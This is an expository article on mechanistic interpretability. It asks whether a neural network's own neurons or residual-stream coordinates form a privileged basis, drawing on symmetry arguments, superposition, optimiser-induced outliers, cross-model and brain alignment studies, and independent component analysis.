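# Is there a privileged basis for describing what a neural network computes?

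## What is a basis, and what would make one privileged?

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The input may encode the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, and the output may be a guess at what the photograph shows or which word comes next. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines the steps by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. Training doesn't require anyone to understand how the finished network produces its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out after training.

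A neural network's internal activity can be written as lists of numbers, and each list can be rewritten in endlessly many coordinate systems without losing information. Yet a claim like "this unit detects French text" or "this direction carries deception" depends on a particular coordinate system. So it matters whether some coordinate system belongs to the network itself, or whether each one reflects the analyst's method.

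### Vectors, bases and dictionaries

A typical layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights (a matrix), and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to each entry of the result. A common one is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The list of numbers at one layer for a given input is called an activation vector, and each entry belongs to one unit, or neuron.

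Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, pass a vector through the whole network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. It is the sum of the original encoding of a word and everything that earlier layers have added. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding a vector.

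An activation vector with two entries is a point on a plane. The vector (3, 1) lies three steps along the first axis and one step along the second. Those two axes form a basis, which is a set of directions that can be combined to build every vector in exactly one way. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) form another basis. Two steps along (1, 1) and one along (1, −1) also lead to (3, 1), so the coordinates in this basis are 2 and 1. Rewriting the same point in new coordinates is called a change of basis. In a network, the native basis is the one with an axis for each unit.

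The span of a set of directions is everything you can build by adding up multiples of them. Both bases above span the whole plane. If we include (1, 0) alongside (1, 1) and (1, −1), the span stays the same, but there is now a second way to write (3, 1), as one step along (1, 1) plus two along (1, 0). Interpretability researchers call such a set of directions a dictionary, and call it overcomplete when it has more members than the space has dimensions. An overcomplete dictionary is more flexible, but its descriptions are no longer unique, so we need a further rule to choose among them. The usual rule is to choose the description that uses the fewest members, but that doesn't help here because both use two.

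Researchers look for other directions because a vector with thousands of entries is unreadable. If it breaks up into parts that each keep a stable meaning, a person can study the parts one at a time. These parts are called features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried several definitions of a feature in *Toy Models of Superposition* and were happy with none. Letting any function of the input count as a feature seemed too loose to them, because "cat" and "car" look like features while "cat + car" and "cat − car" look like mixtures. But the two mixtures are also a basis for the same plane, and the algebra gives no reason to reject them. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), uses a stricter definition, in which a feature's activity must predict a concept and also causally affect how the model expresses it. Even then, they add, the structure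 that a researcher finds may be one of many that meet the test.

### Rotating a layer

Whether a change of basis affects a network's output depends on the operations the network applies to its hidden vector. Suppose two layers have no activation function between them. The first turns an input x into the hidden vector h = W₁x, and the second turns h into the output W₂h. For any rotation R, we can replace W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂R⁻¹, where R⁻¹ is the reverse rotation. The hidden vector becomes Rh, so its units generally have different values, but the output is unchanged because W₂R⁻¹RW₁x = W₂W₁x.

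In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) use this example to show that a single neuron in such a network could represent anything. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) makes the point with a random walk through the weights of a two-layer linear network. The hidden vectors change continuously during the walk, while the output stays the same.

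Put a ReLU between the layers and the cancellation fails. Let h = (1, −1) and let R be a rotation by 45°. Rotating first gives Rh = (1.41, 0), and ReLU leaves that alone:

ReLU(Rh) = (1.41, 0).

Applying ReLU first turns h into (1, 0), and rotating afterwards gives

R·ReLU(h) = (0.71, 0.71).

The two orders give different results, so R⁻¹ in the next layer no longer restores the original, and no other repair can either. For example, the original layer turns the hidden vectors (−1, 0.5) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0.5) and (0, 0), which are still different. After the rotation, both vectors have only negative or zero entries, so ReLU sends both to (0, 0) and the next layer cannot recover the difference between them.

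Two kinds of transformation give the same result whether they are applied before or after a ReLU. One is reordering the units, and the other is multiplying a unit by a positive number c, since ReLU(ct) = c·ReLU(t). Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* that the only invertible matrices with this property are combinations of these two, and found the corresponding transformations for other activation functions. According to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), GELU and SiLU allow only reordering, while tanh allows reordering and changes of sign. That result doesn't cover the gated layers in model families such as LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma, which allow rescaling by any number except zero. In all these cases, the transformations change at most the order, scale or sign of the axes, so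 the set of lines along which the axes lie stays the same.

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) draws what looks like the opposite conclusion, that hidden vectors have meaning only up to any invertible change of coordinates. Cain trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then multiplied its hidden vectors by an invertible matrix and applied the inverse in the final classifier. Every prediction stayed the same, but the apparent similarities between inputs changed. When Cain listed each input's ten nearest neighbours by the angle between hidden vectors, the lists before and after had an overlap score of 0.72, which corresponds to one or two neighbours in ten being different.

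The experiment is a reason to be careful about reading meaning into which inputs lie close together, but it doesn't refute the ReLU argument. Cain's matrix acts where only a linear classifier uses the result, and it is an extra step that the original network did not contain. Adding it leaves the function from input to output unchanged but slightly changes the machine that computes it. There are no special axes to find in the function alone, though there may well be some in how this machine computes it.

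### More features than axes

Even where the activation function fixes the axes, single neurons are often a poor guide to what a network represents. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that partly overlap. An n-dimensional space has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks in 2022. In one experiment, a network had to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When features were active most of the time, it represented the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions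 arranged as a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a smaller case that shows how this can work. Three features lie on a plane at 120° to one another, in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first is active, with strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 0). We read off each feature by measuring how far the vector extends along that feature's direction, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, leaving exactly the right answer. But if all three features are active with equal strength, their directions add up to (0, 0), which is also the vector for no active features, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. The scheme therefore works only if features are seldom active together.

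If large models use superposition, they have more features than axes, so no basis can give every feature its own axis. This is the main reason the field is interested in overcomplete dictionaries. But polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features are at right angles to each other but turned 45° from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. Rotating the basis by 45° is enough to separate them. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

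### Five meanings of "privileged"

The 2021 framework paper by Elhage and colleagues spoke of a privileged basis when some aspect of a model's architecture encourages features to line up with the axes. That joins a fact about the arithmetic to a prediction about what training will produce. Other writers have since attached the word to further properties. There are at least five claims here, and each needs its own evidence:

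- Computation: the network's operations treat these axes differently from others, as ReLU does.
- Alignment: features tend to lie along these axes.
- Recurrence: systems trained independently arrive at the same axes.
- Recovery: a stated method, given the data, returns these axes and no others.
- Use: a description in terms of these axes predicts or controls behaviour better than its rivals do.

A basis can be privileged in one of these senses without being privileged in another. In an untrained ReLU layer with random weights, the computation already depends on the choice of axes, but there is no reason to expect features to lie along them. Brown and colleagues found that rotating the layers of a trained image classifier ruins its accuracy, yet the same neurons do not recur in networks trained from different random starts. Conversely, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases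 in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found unusually large values along individual axes of a model that works practically as well after a rotation.

Separately trained networks can behave alike without the same basis recurring in each. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes transformers trained from different random seeds whose read-outs agree well (R² = 0.81, where 1 would be perfect), although the internal frames in which they compute are no more alike than chance would produce. The task determined only the axis on which the answer appears, while the rest depended on the seed. The paper concludes that part of a network's internal organisation "is not a fact about the model", and that engineers could therefore choose that part in advance to make the network easier to read, without harming the model.

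Recovery alone is easy to achieve. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. As long as no two of those variances are equal, it returns the same axes every time, apart from their signs, even when the data are pure noise. Use is also possible without recovery. Researchers can make a language model more likely to refuse requests by adding a single direction to its activations, but Barez and colleagues note that this does not show that the direction is the only one that works, or that it captures everything about how the model represents refusal.

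### Identifiable up to what?

No method recovers features completely. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) identifies two ambiguities that always remain, the order of the features and their scale. Scale is arbitrary because doubling the length of a feature's direction and halving its coefficients produces the same activations. Researchers therefore say that features are identifiable *up to* some ambiguity, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions narrow the candidates to a family but give no way to choose among its members.

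How much this matters depends on the family. Suppose the true factors behind some data are Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃. In an example from *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), a method returns 2Z₃, −Z₁ and 0.5Z₂. The factors are still separate, and only their labels, signs and units have changed. A method that returns Z₁ + Z₂, Z₁ − Z₂ and Z₃ also loses no information, but its first two outputs don't correspond to any single original factor. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), strong identifiability allows only reordering, rescaling and a constant offset, while weak identifiability allows multiplication by a matrix. Strong identifiability generally requires stronger assumptions.

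Without such assumptions, labels on a model's individual coordinates are unstable, however well the model fits. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider a model that compresses data into a few internal coordinates and then rebuilds the data from them. Scrambling the coordinates in any reversible way, then unscrambling them before the rebuilding step, leaves the error unchanged. One solution might have separate coordinates for speech and music, while an equally good solution blends the two.

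Some purposes don't require identifying individual features. Joshi and colleagues suggest that sorting inputs into two classes tolerates any linear remixing, that steering a model may need only the right group of directions, and that editing one piece of knowledge needs the individual feature. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) uses "statistical identifiability" to mean that retraining yields the same representation up to a simple transformation. A method could meet that standard and still fail to separate speech from music, returning the same mixture every time.

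We can ask of any method that claims to find a network's features what it assumes, what it leaves ambiguous, and what the analyst chose. Using the native axes of a ReLU layer assumes that the activation function acts on each unit separately, and it leaves the units' order and positive scale ambiguous. The analyst's choices include which layer to look at and, as Cain's experiment shows, what counts as the same network.

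That last kind of choice can change the answer a great deal. Transformers normalise the residual stream before each layer reads it, and then usually multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. Elhage and colleagues (2021) folded those gains into the neighbouring weight matrices, after which one can rotate the stream freely. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) leaves the gains in place, and for a common form of normalisation the only changes of basis then allowed are reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates. Both treatments describe the same function, but the residual stream has special axes, fixed up to order and sign, only in the second.

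## Do a network's own neurons form a privileged basis?

Researchers use the word "neurons" for two sets of numbers in a transformer, and the case for a privileged basis is different for each. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. An MLP multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies an activation function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix before adding it back to the stream. The entries of the longer list are the MLP neurons. Researchers also call the residual stream's own entries neurons, or units, but no activation function acts on these individually.

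### Which operations fix the axes

The earlier argument about ReLU applies directly to MLP neurons, so we can reorder them but not rotate them. We can rotate the residual stream, because layers write to it and read from it through matrices. As with the two linear layers in the earlier example, we can apply any rotation R to everything that layers write and undo it in the matrices that read. The rotation also preserves addition, because R(a + b) = Ra + Rb.

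The table gives the changes of basis that each operation allows, meaning those that a suitable change to the neighbouring weights can cancel.

| Operation | Where it acts | Changes of basis it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication and addition | Residual stream | Any invertible one |
| Division by the vector's overall size | Residual stream | Rotations |
| Subtraction of the entries' average | Residual stream | Rotations that keep the direction (1, 1, …, 1) |
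| A separate learned gain for each coordinate | Residual stream | Reorderings and sign flips, unless the gains move into the matrices |
| Dot product of queries and keys | Inside an attention head | Any invertible one for the queries, with a matching one for the keys |
| ReLU or GELU on each entry | MLP neurons | Reorderings, plus positive rescaling for ReLU |

Normalisation divides a vector by its size, which rules out stretching the space but still allows rotation, because rotation leaves sizes unchanged. LayerNorm, an older form of normalisation, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out one direction but none of the axes. Only the gains scale each coordinate separately, and they can be absorbed into the neighbouring matrices. Many current models also rotate pairs of query and key entries by an angle that depends on the word's position. This restricts the choice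 of basis inside an attention head but not in the residual stream.

In theory, the stream's coordinates should have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues (2023) worked out that a large feature would then be spread over all d coordinates, with about 1/√d of its size in each. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, that is less than 3%.

### Outliers in the residual stream

Real models don't look like that. Tim Dettmers had found that certain coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues saw the same thing in a model with 200 million parameters. They counted any value above 6 or below -6 as an outlier, and 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer had outliers.

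The threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so they also used kurtosis, which measures how far a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. For entries x that average zero, it is

kurtosis = mean(x⁴) / (mean(x²))².

Numbers drawn from a normal distribution have a kurtosis of 3. In a high-dimensional space, the entries of a random direction roughly follow a normal distribution, and so do the entries of a sum of random directions. If features pointed in random directions, each activation vector should therefore have a kurtosis of about 3. A vector with 99 entries of 1 or −1 and one entry of 10 has a kurtosis of about 25, which a random rotation would reduce to about 3. The trained model's activations also had a kurtosis far above 3, and a random rotation reduced it to almost exactly 3.

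A kurtosis above 3 is evidence of special axes, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule them out, because the features' activity might happen to follow a normal distribution.

### The search for a cause

LayerNorm was the obvious possible cause of the outliers. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that doesn't subtract the average and has a single gain for the whole vector, so it works the same way in any rotated basis. The model performed just as well, and the outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

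Another possible explanation was rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding a large number to a small one loses some of the small one's digits. A model might therefore do better if it keeps large and small features in separate coordinates. If so, rotating a trained model's coordinates should raise its loss, but the average increase was much smaller than the variation between models trained from different random seeds.

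One transformer trained with a single fixed rotation between the stream and all of its layers, and another trained with a different rotation at every read and write. Both learned as well as an ordinary transformer, so transformers don't need special axes in the stream. The kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3 in both models. But with the single rotation, the outliers reappeared in the coordinates where the layers compute, while with many different rotations they almost vanished. The outliers seem to arise when all the layers compute in the same coordinates and each adds a little to the effect.

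That left the optimiser, the rule that adjusts the weights during training. Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights in whichever direction reduces the error fastest. Adam, the optimiser that most language models use, also divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been, which makes the result depend on the coordinates. Suppose the error of a model with two weights falls fastest in the direction (1, 0.1). Gradient descent moves in that direction, but Adam's first step divides each entry by its own size, so it goes in the direction (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates so that the first axis points in the steepest direction, gradient descent takes the same step as before, but Adam now moves along that axis instead of in its original direction.

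Elhage and colleagues had ruled out the alternatives they could think of, but hadn't shown that Adam was responsible. Training the same model with and without Adam tests this directly. In a 12-million-parameter transformer trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with gradient descent plus momentum, which treats all directions alike. Both versions reached the same loss, although gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps.

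This is strong evidence that Adam causes the outliers, at least in a model of that size. The extra steps mean that repeating the experiment on a large model would take a lot of compute. The experiment also doesn't explain how Adam's updates add up to a few enormous coordinates, or what those coordinates represent, if anything. High kurtosis shows that some axes are statistically unusual, but not that features lie along them.

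### Moving the axes

Activation functions, like optimisers, can make activity line up with particular directions. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. Bird used gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam, left out normalisation, and chose starting weights that favoured no direction. Only the activation function could then favour some axes over others. Bird designed functions that apply tanh along a chosen set of directions instead of along the neurons.

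Bird measured where the activity gathered by sweeping a cone around the planes spanned by pairs of these directions and counting the activation vectors inside it. In the main example, the layer had 24 neurons and 48 chosen directions, and the cone reached about 26° to each side. The count was low at every angle before training, but afterwards it rose whenever the cone passed a chosen direction and fell in between. Activity clustered along the neuron axes only when the activation function acted along them.

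The layer that Bird measured had no activation function just before it, so the function did not simply squeeze the vectors towards its own directions, which would have been a trivial result. Instead, training must have adjusted the earlier weights to move the vectors towards those directions. This is the most direct evidence we have that an operation's axes influence where a network's activity lies. Neurons are special in these networks only because we normally apply the activation function to them.

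However, the clustering was uneven. In some planes the cone contained around 90% of the data at its peak, but in many others it contained almost none, and Bird could not fully explain the difference. The networks were also tiny. In a large language model, the optimiser, the normalisation and the activation function could each favour different axes, and Bird expects that these effects would interfere with one another.

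### Do separate networks share axes?

If the task or the architecture determines the axes, independently trained networks should arrive at similar axes. In 2023 the evidence seemed to contradict this. Brown and colleagues matched the neurons of pairs of image classifiers trained from different random starts, making each pair as similar as possible. The similarity hardly changed as they widened the networks by up to 32 times. At all but the smallest widths, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones.

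Within a single network, though, the axes clearly mattered. Retraining the later layers did not repair the damage from a rotation, and rotating successive layers was about as harmful as leaving them untrained. A simple way to make two networks agree was to copy the first two blocks of layers from one into the other and freeze them before training the rest.

Brown and colleagues asked whether training leads to one particular basis. A weaker claim is that native axes match across networks better than other axes would. Khosla and Williams (2023) tested this in *Soft Matching Distance* by gradually rotating one network's activations and measuring how well its units still matched those of another. If the axes were arbitrary, the rotation would make no difference. They found above-chance agreement across image networks with different architectures and training data. This doesn't contradict Brown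 and colleagues, since units can match poorly and still match better than they would after a rotation.

*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025; full study published in 2026) extended the test to recordings from brains. The axes were consistent between individual people, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brain areas and networks trained on the same sense, such as vision or hearing. Image networks develop tuning to faces and food similar to the brain's, even though nothing in their training marks faces or food as important. This suggests that the brain's tuning may not be explained by how much those things matter to people.

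A possible reason is that some axes work better than others when a network has an activation function. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 small image classifiers, rewarding half for matching the axes of a reference network and half for not matching them. The networks trained to match were more accurate at every layer tested, and the difference grew in deeper layers. However, the measure of matching is sensitive to the overall arrangement of the activations as well as to individual axes. The networks trained to differ may have been less accurate because they had to avoid a good arrangement, rather than good axes. The comparison also doesn't show how either group would have performed against networks trained without such a reward.

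Robinson (2025) found that whether a network develops specialised neurons like those in the brain depends on how it is trained, and not strictly on its architecture.

### Twelve language models

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues applied the rotation test to language models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (November 2026). They examined the residual stream, where the symmetry argument predicts no special axes, in 12 models from six families, with up to 3 billion parameters. Three were Mamba models, which are not transformers.

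The test has four steps:

1. Feed the same 627 sentences to two models and record the activity of every unit.
2. For each unit in one model, use part of the data to find the single unit in the other whose activity correlates with it most strongly, whether positively or negatively.
3. Measure the correlation of each pair on sentences that played no part in the matching, and average over all the pairs.
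4. Repeat this after turning one model's axes by a growing fraction of a random rotation.

Rotation leaves the distances between activation vectors unchanged, so if it lowers the score, some of the agreement depends on the axes. De Varda and colleagues compared Pythia-160M, a small open model, with the 11 others and with a second copy of itself trained from a different random seed. Correlation fell in all 12 comparisons, from an average of 0.27 in the native basis to 0.25 after a full rotation. The second copy of Pythia matched best, at 0.30, but rotation reduced its score by about as much as the others'.

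They then replaced the second model with brain recordings from nine people who had read the same sentences in a scanner. For each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, they looked for the model unit that best predicted its response. Rotating the model's axes reduced the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 (17%) in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 (27%) in another. The correlation fell for all 12 models in both experiments. The correlations are low partly because the recordings are noisy. Even in the more reliable voxels that the researchers selected, responses to the same sentences on different occasions had average correlations of only 0.09 and 0.13.

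The remaining targets were linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, whether an invented word has the right ending, or how pleasant people find a word's meaning. Here too the native axes did better on average, by 0.018 to 0.054 depending on the type of feature. The advantage appeared in at least 9 of the 12 models for every type.

The consistency is hard to attribute to chance. If native and rotated axes were equally good, the chance of 12 independent differences all favoring the same type of axes would be 1 in 2,048. The comparisons between models aren't fully independent, because all of them involve Pythia-160M, but the brain and the linguistic features are separate targets and gave the same result. The effect in the second brain experiment is more fragile. It became marginal when de Varda and colleagues matched only positive correlations, which they attribute to a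 peculiarity of the largest GPT-2 model.

The effect is small. A correlation of 0.27 with the native axes means that one unit accounts for about 7% of the variation in its partner, and a correlation of 0.25 with random axes means about 6%. More than 90% of the correlation remains when random axes replace the native ones. Random axes do so well because there are hundreds to choose from, and when two models arrange sentences in similar ways, one of those axes will usually correlate with any given target to some extent. The experiment shows that training does not choose the residual stream's coordinates entirely at random, but it gives little reason to expect that a model can be understood one coordinate at a time.

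De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the highest score, and it beat the native axes for every model and target. They give figures for the brain data that cover all language-responsive voxels:

| Axes | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Random rotation | 0.037 | 0.036 |
| Native | 0.044 | 0.047 |
| Best rotation found | 0.057 | 0.067 |

On these figures, the native axes are about a third of the way from random axes to the best ones. De Varda and colleagues report a larger gap between the native and best axes for the other models and the linguistic features. They call the native axes "partially canonical".

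Finding the best rotation does not show that it is the model's true basis, because the search uses the target. For a single label, the search amounts to turning one axis onto the direction that best predicts that label. One shared rotation did almost as well on all 16 linguistic tasks as a separate rotation for each, but this is weaker evidence for a true basis than it seems, because the tasks involve only 23 quantities and even the smallest models have hundreds of axes to align with them.

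The native advantage comes mostly from training. De Varda and colleagues followed pairs of Pythia models of five sizes from their random starting weights to the end of training. The gap between native and rotated scores grew from an average of 0.003, which is not reliably different from zero, to 0.014, and it was still growing at the last checkpoint. They again suspect Adam, but have not tested their explanation. Each MLP neuron writes to the stream through its own set of weights, and Adam scales the updates to those weights separately. If a coordinate comes to receive most of its input from a few MLP neurons, it may inherit their tuning.

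They also trained simple linear predictors of the linguistic features and found that a few units carried more of the weight in the native basis than in random rotations. They take this to mean that the native basis lets later computations read a feature from a small number of units, which could reduce interference between features. But because they trained the predictors themselves, the experiment doesn't show that the models' later layers read the features in the same way.

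In vision networks and the sensory areas of the brain, the native axes come much closer to the best rotation. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may require a single vector to carry more kinds of information at once, leaving less room for each kind to have its own axis.

### Could a hard task force shared axes?

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, give a mathematical reason why separate networks might share axes. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns the activity of one into the activity of the other, and strongly aligned if each unit in one corresponds to a single unit in the other, up to scale. Weak alignment doesn't normally imply shared axes. But they prove that if two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, with a function such as ReLU between them, they must be strongly aligned at the earlier layer, at least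 for the units the task uses.

The proof for ReLU relies on the bend in its graph at zero. Suppose network A has two units with inputs z₁ and z₂. The layer's output bends along the lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0. Suppose network B holds the same information, rotated by 45°. Its output bends along z₁ = z₂ and z₁ = −z₂. An invertible linear map can't remove or move a bend, so no such map can turn A's output into B's. If such a map does relate two layers' outputs, their bends must be in the same places, so their axes must be the same.

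The theorem guarantees that at least m/d of the axes match, where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number of units that any network of the same design needs there to do the task well enough. If a task needs 80 units, that is at least 80% of the axes in a layer of 100 units, but only 8% in a layer of 1,000.

A second theorem addresses the assumption that adjacent layers are weakly aligned. Yamins and Nayebi prove that in networks with no surplus units, weak alignment at the last layer implies weak alignment at all earlier layers. Networks that solve the same hard task with as few units as possible would therefore have to share their axes at every layer.

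Real networks usually have more units than their task needs. The guarantee would be weak for Brown and colleagues' widest classifiers, and their neurons did fail to match. For large language models, it is hard to know how many units the task needs. Yamins and Nayebi also give versions of their theorems for networks that are only approximately aligned, which is the realistic case. But all of this concerns layers where an activation function acts on each unit. De Varda and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't predict shared axes in the residual stream, though they found some there. The theory also doesn't imply that shared axes will make sense to a person.

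### Circuits made of neurons

Even if the arithmetic of an MLP privileges its neurons, they could still be useless for explaining the model, for instance if every behaviour depended on thousands of them. Interpretability researchers try to explain a behaviour by finding a circuit, a small set of units and connections that accounts for it. Many researchers expected circuits of neurons to be far larger than circuits of features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reconstruct activations by combining a few entries from a large dictionary.

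Recent results suggest otherwise. According to de Varda and colleagues, Arora and colleagues showed in 2026 that circuits traced through MLP neurons are as sparse as those built from SAE features. De Varda and colleagues also cite an October 2026 paper by Shabalin and Piotrowski on transcoders, which imitate an MLP with a large dictionary, much as an SAE rebuilds activations. The paper's title calls many transcoder features "neurons in disguise".

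In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) goes much further and argues that the field misread its best-known evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in the last layer seemed interpretable. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture and the weak tools of the time. He reports that with later improvements to the architecture, and the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret, and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

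If this is right, researchers could study networks directly, without first training another network to untangle them. Cammarata presents it as a working hypothesis, and what counts as "easy to interpret" depends on who is judging and what they accept as an explanation. A convincing label for a neuron also doesn't show that the neuron does only what the label says, or that no other set of directions would support equally good labels. Sparse circuits are better evidence because they connect neurons to behaviour. But circuits of neurons and circuits of SAE features are equally sparse, so sparsity doesn't single out neurons as the one correct description.

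These results do not conflict with the weak effect in the residual stream, because De Varda and colleagues measured a different set of numbers and tested only whether a unit carries more information about a target than a random direction does. A unit can pass that test and still respond to many unrelated things.

### Directions defined by their effects

Directions in the residual stream can also stand out because of what they do, whichever coordinates we write them in. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues find such directions with a method they call the Jacobian lens. They calculate how a small change to the stream at one layer would affect the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. Averaging these effects over a thousand prompts gives a matrix J. The model's output matrix,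 W, turns the final layer into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Each row of WJ is a direction in the earlier layer that makes the model more disposed to produce a particular word or fragment, now or later.

These directions don't depend on the native axes. If we rotate the stream and adjust the weights to match, the directions rotate too, and every score stays the same. Gurnee and colleagues call the representations built from these directions "privileged" because suppressing them left the model able to write fluently and draw many simple inferences, but poor at more complex reasoning that it did not write out.

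These directions are privileged in the sense of use, but they form an overcomplete dictionary rather than a basis, because the vocabulary has more words than the stream has dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few directions to be active at once and acknowledge that the exact number is somewhat arbitrary. The set of directions also depends on the prompts used in the average and on the model's vocabulary. In the basic method, a concept that takes several word fragments to write has no direction of its own.

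Guda (2026) proposes something similar, with the model's current prediction as the reference point. Guda removes the direction in the residual stream that stands for the predicted word, then sorts the remaining directions by how much they vary across prompts. In ten models, scrambling the few directions that varied most changed the first word or word fragment of the answer in 64% of cases. Scrambling the next group usually left several words or fragments unchanged, and scrambling a random group left more than 20 unchanged on average.

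Guda's experiment doesn't show that the prediction matters to the ordering around it, which Guda concludes is privileged. The main directions of variation lie at 84–87° to the prediction direction, but almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. Removing the prediction direction should therefore hardly change the others, and sorting by variation alone would probably have picked out much the same groups. The result may show only that directions in which activity varies a lot have more effect on the output than random ones.

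## Does independent component analysis find the brain's own components?

Neuroscientists can rarely directly record the quantities they want to study. An electrode on the scalp picks up signals from many parts of the brain at once, and a single voxel in a brain scan may take part in several processes. So researchers look for better axes than the ones their instruments provide. A common method is independent component analysis (ICA), which splits mixed signals into parts that are as statistically independent as possible. Its main attraction is a theorem that guarantees a unique answer under certain conditions, apart from trivial changes.

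### Unmixing two voices

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce the problem with two people talking in a room that has two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices s₁ and s₂:

x₁ = a₁₁s₁ + a₁₂s₂

x₂ = a₂₁s₁ + a₂₂s₂

The weights depend on how far each speaker is from each microphone. In matrix form this is x = As, where x holds the recordings, s the sources and A the weights. If we knew A, we could recover s by multiplying x by the inverse of A. But we have only x, and must work out both A and s from it.

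As with features, no amount of data can determine the order, sign or scale of the sources. Everything else is fixed if the sources are independent, at most one has a Gaussian (normal) distribution, and A is invertible. Researchers usually credit this theorem to Comon's *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (1994), though Darmois and Skitovich proved the underlying mathematics in the 1950s.

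Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Suppose two signals take the pairs of values (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) equally often. Their correlation is zero, but if the first signal is 1, the second must be 0, so they are not independent. Principal component analysis only removes correlations. ICA usually starts by removing them too and scaling every signal to a variance of 1. It then only has to find a rotation, possibly with a reflection. For two sources, this means finding a single angle.

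### Why Gaussian sources can't be separated

If both sources are Gaussian with equal variance, the probability of a pair of values depends only on its distance from (0, 0). A plot of the data is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so the data contain no information about the angle.

Now suppose each source is equally likely to take any value between −√3 and √3, which gives it a variance of 1. The plot is then a filled square whose edges are parallel to the source axes. The only rotations and reflections that leave the square unchanged are the ones that reorder the sources or flip their signs.

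Excess kurtosis, the measure used earlier to detect outliers, turns this into a search procedure. It is 0 for a Gaussian signal and −1.2 for one of these uniform sources. In a direction at angle θ to the first axis, the signal is s₁cos θ + s₂sin θ, and its excess kurtosis is

−1.2 × (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

This is −1.2 along either axis, −0.75 at 30° and −0.6 at 45°. We can therefore find the sources by looking for the directions in which the signal is least Gaussian. The same approach works for many other distributions, because adding independent signals generally makes the result more Gaussian.

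A proof by Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explains why one Gaussian source is harmless and two are not. With two sources it is short. Let L₁ and L₂ be the logarithms of the sources' probability densities, and assume they are smooth. Suppose that rotating the sources by θ gives two signals that are also independent. The logarithm of their joint density is then a function of one signal plus a function of the other, so its mixed second derivative must be zero. Working out that derivative in terms of the sources gives

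sin θ cos θ × (L₁″(s₁) − L₂″(s₂)) = 0.

Either sin θ cos θ = 0, or L₁″(s₁) = L₂″(s₂) for every pair of values. In the first case, the angle is a multiple of 90°, and the rotation only reorders the sources or changes their signs. In the second case, both second derivatives must be constant because the two sources vary separately, so both sources must be Gaussian. A single non-Gaussian source is enough to rule out the second case.

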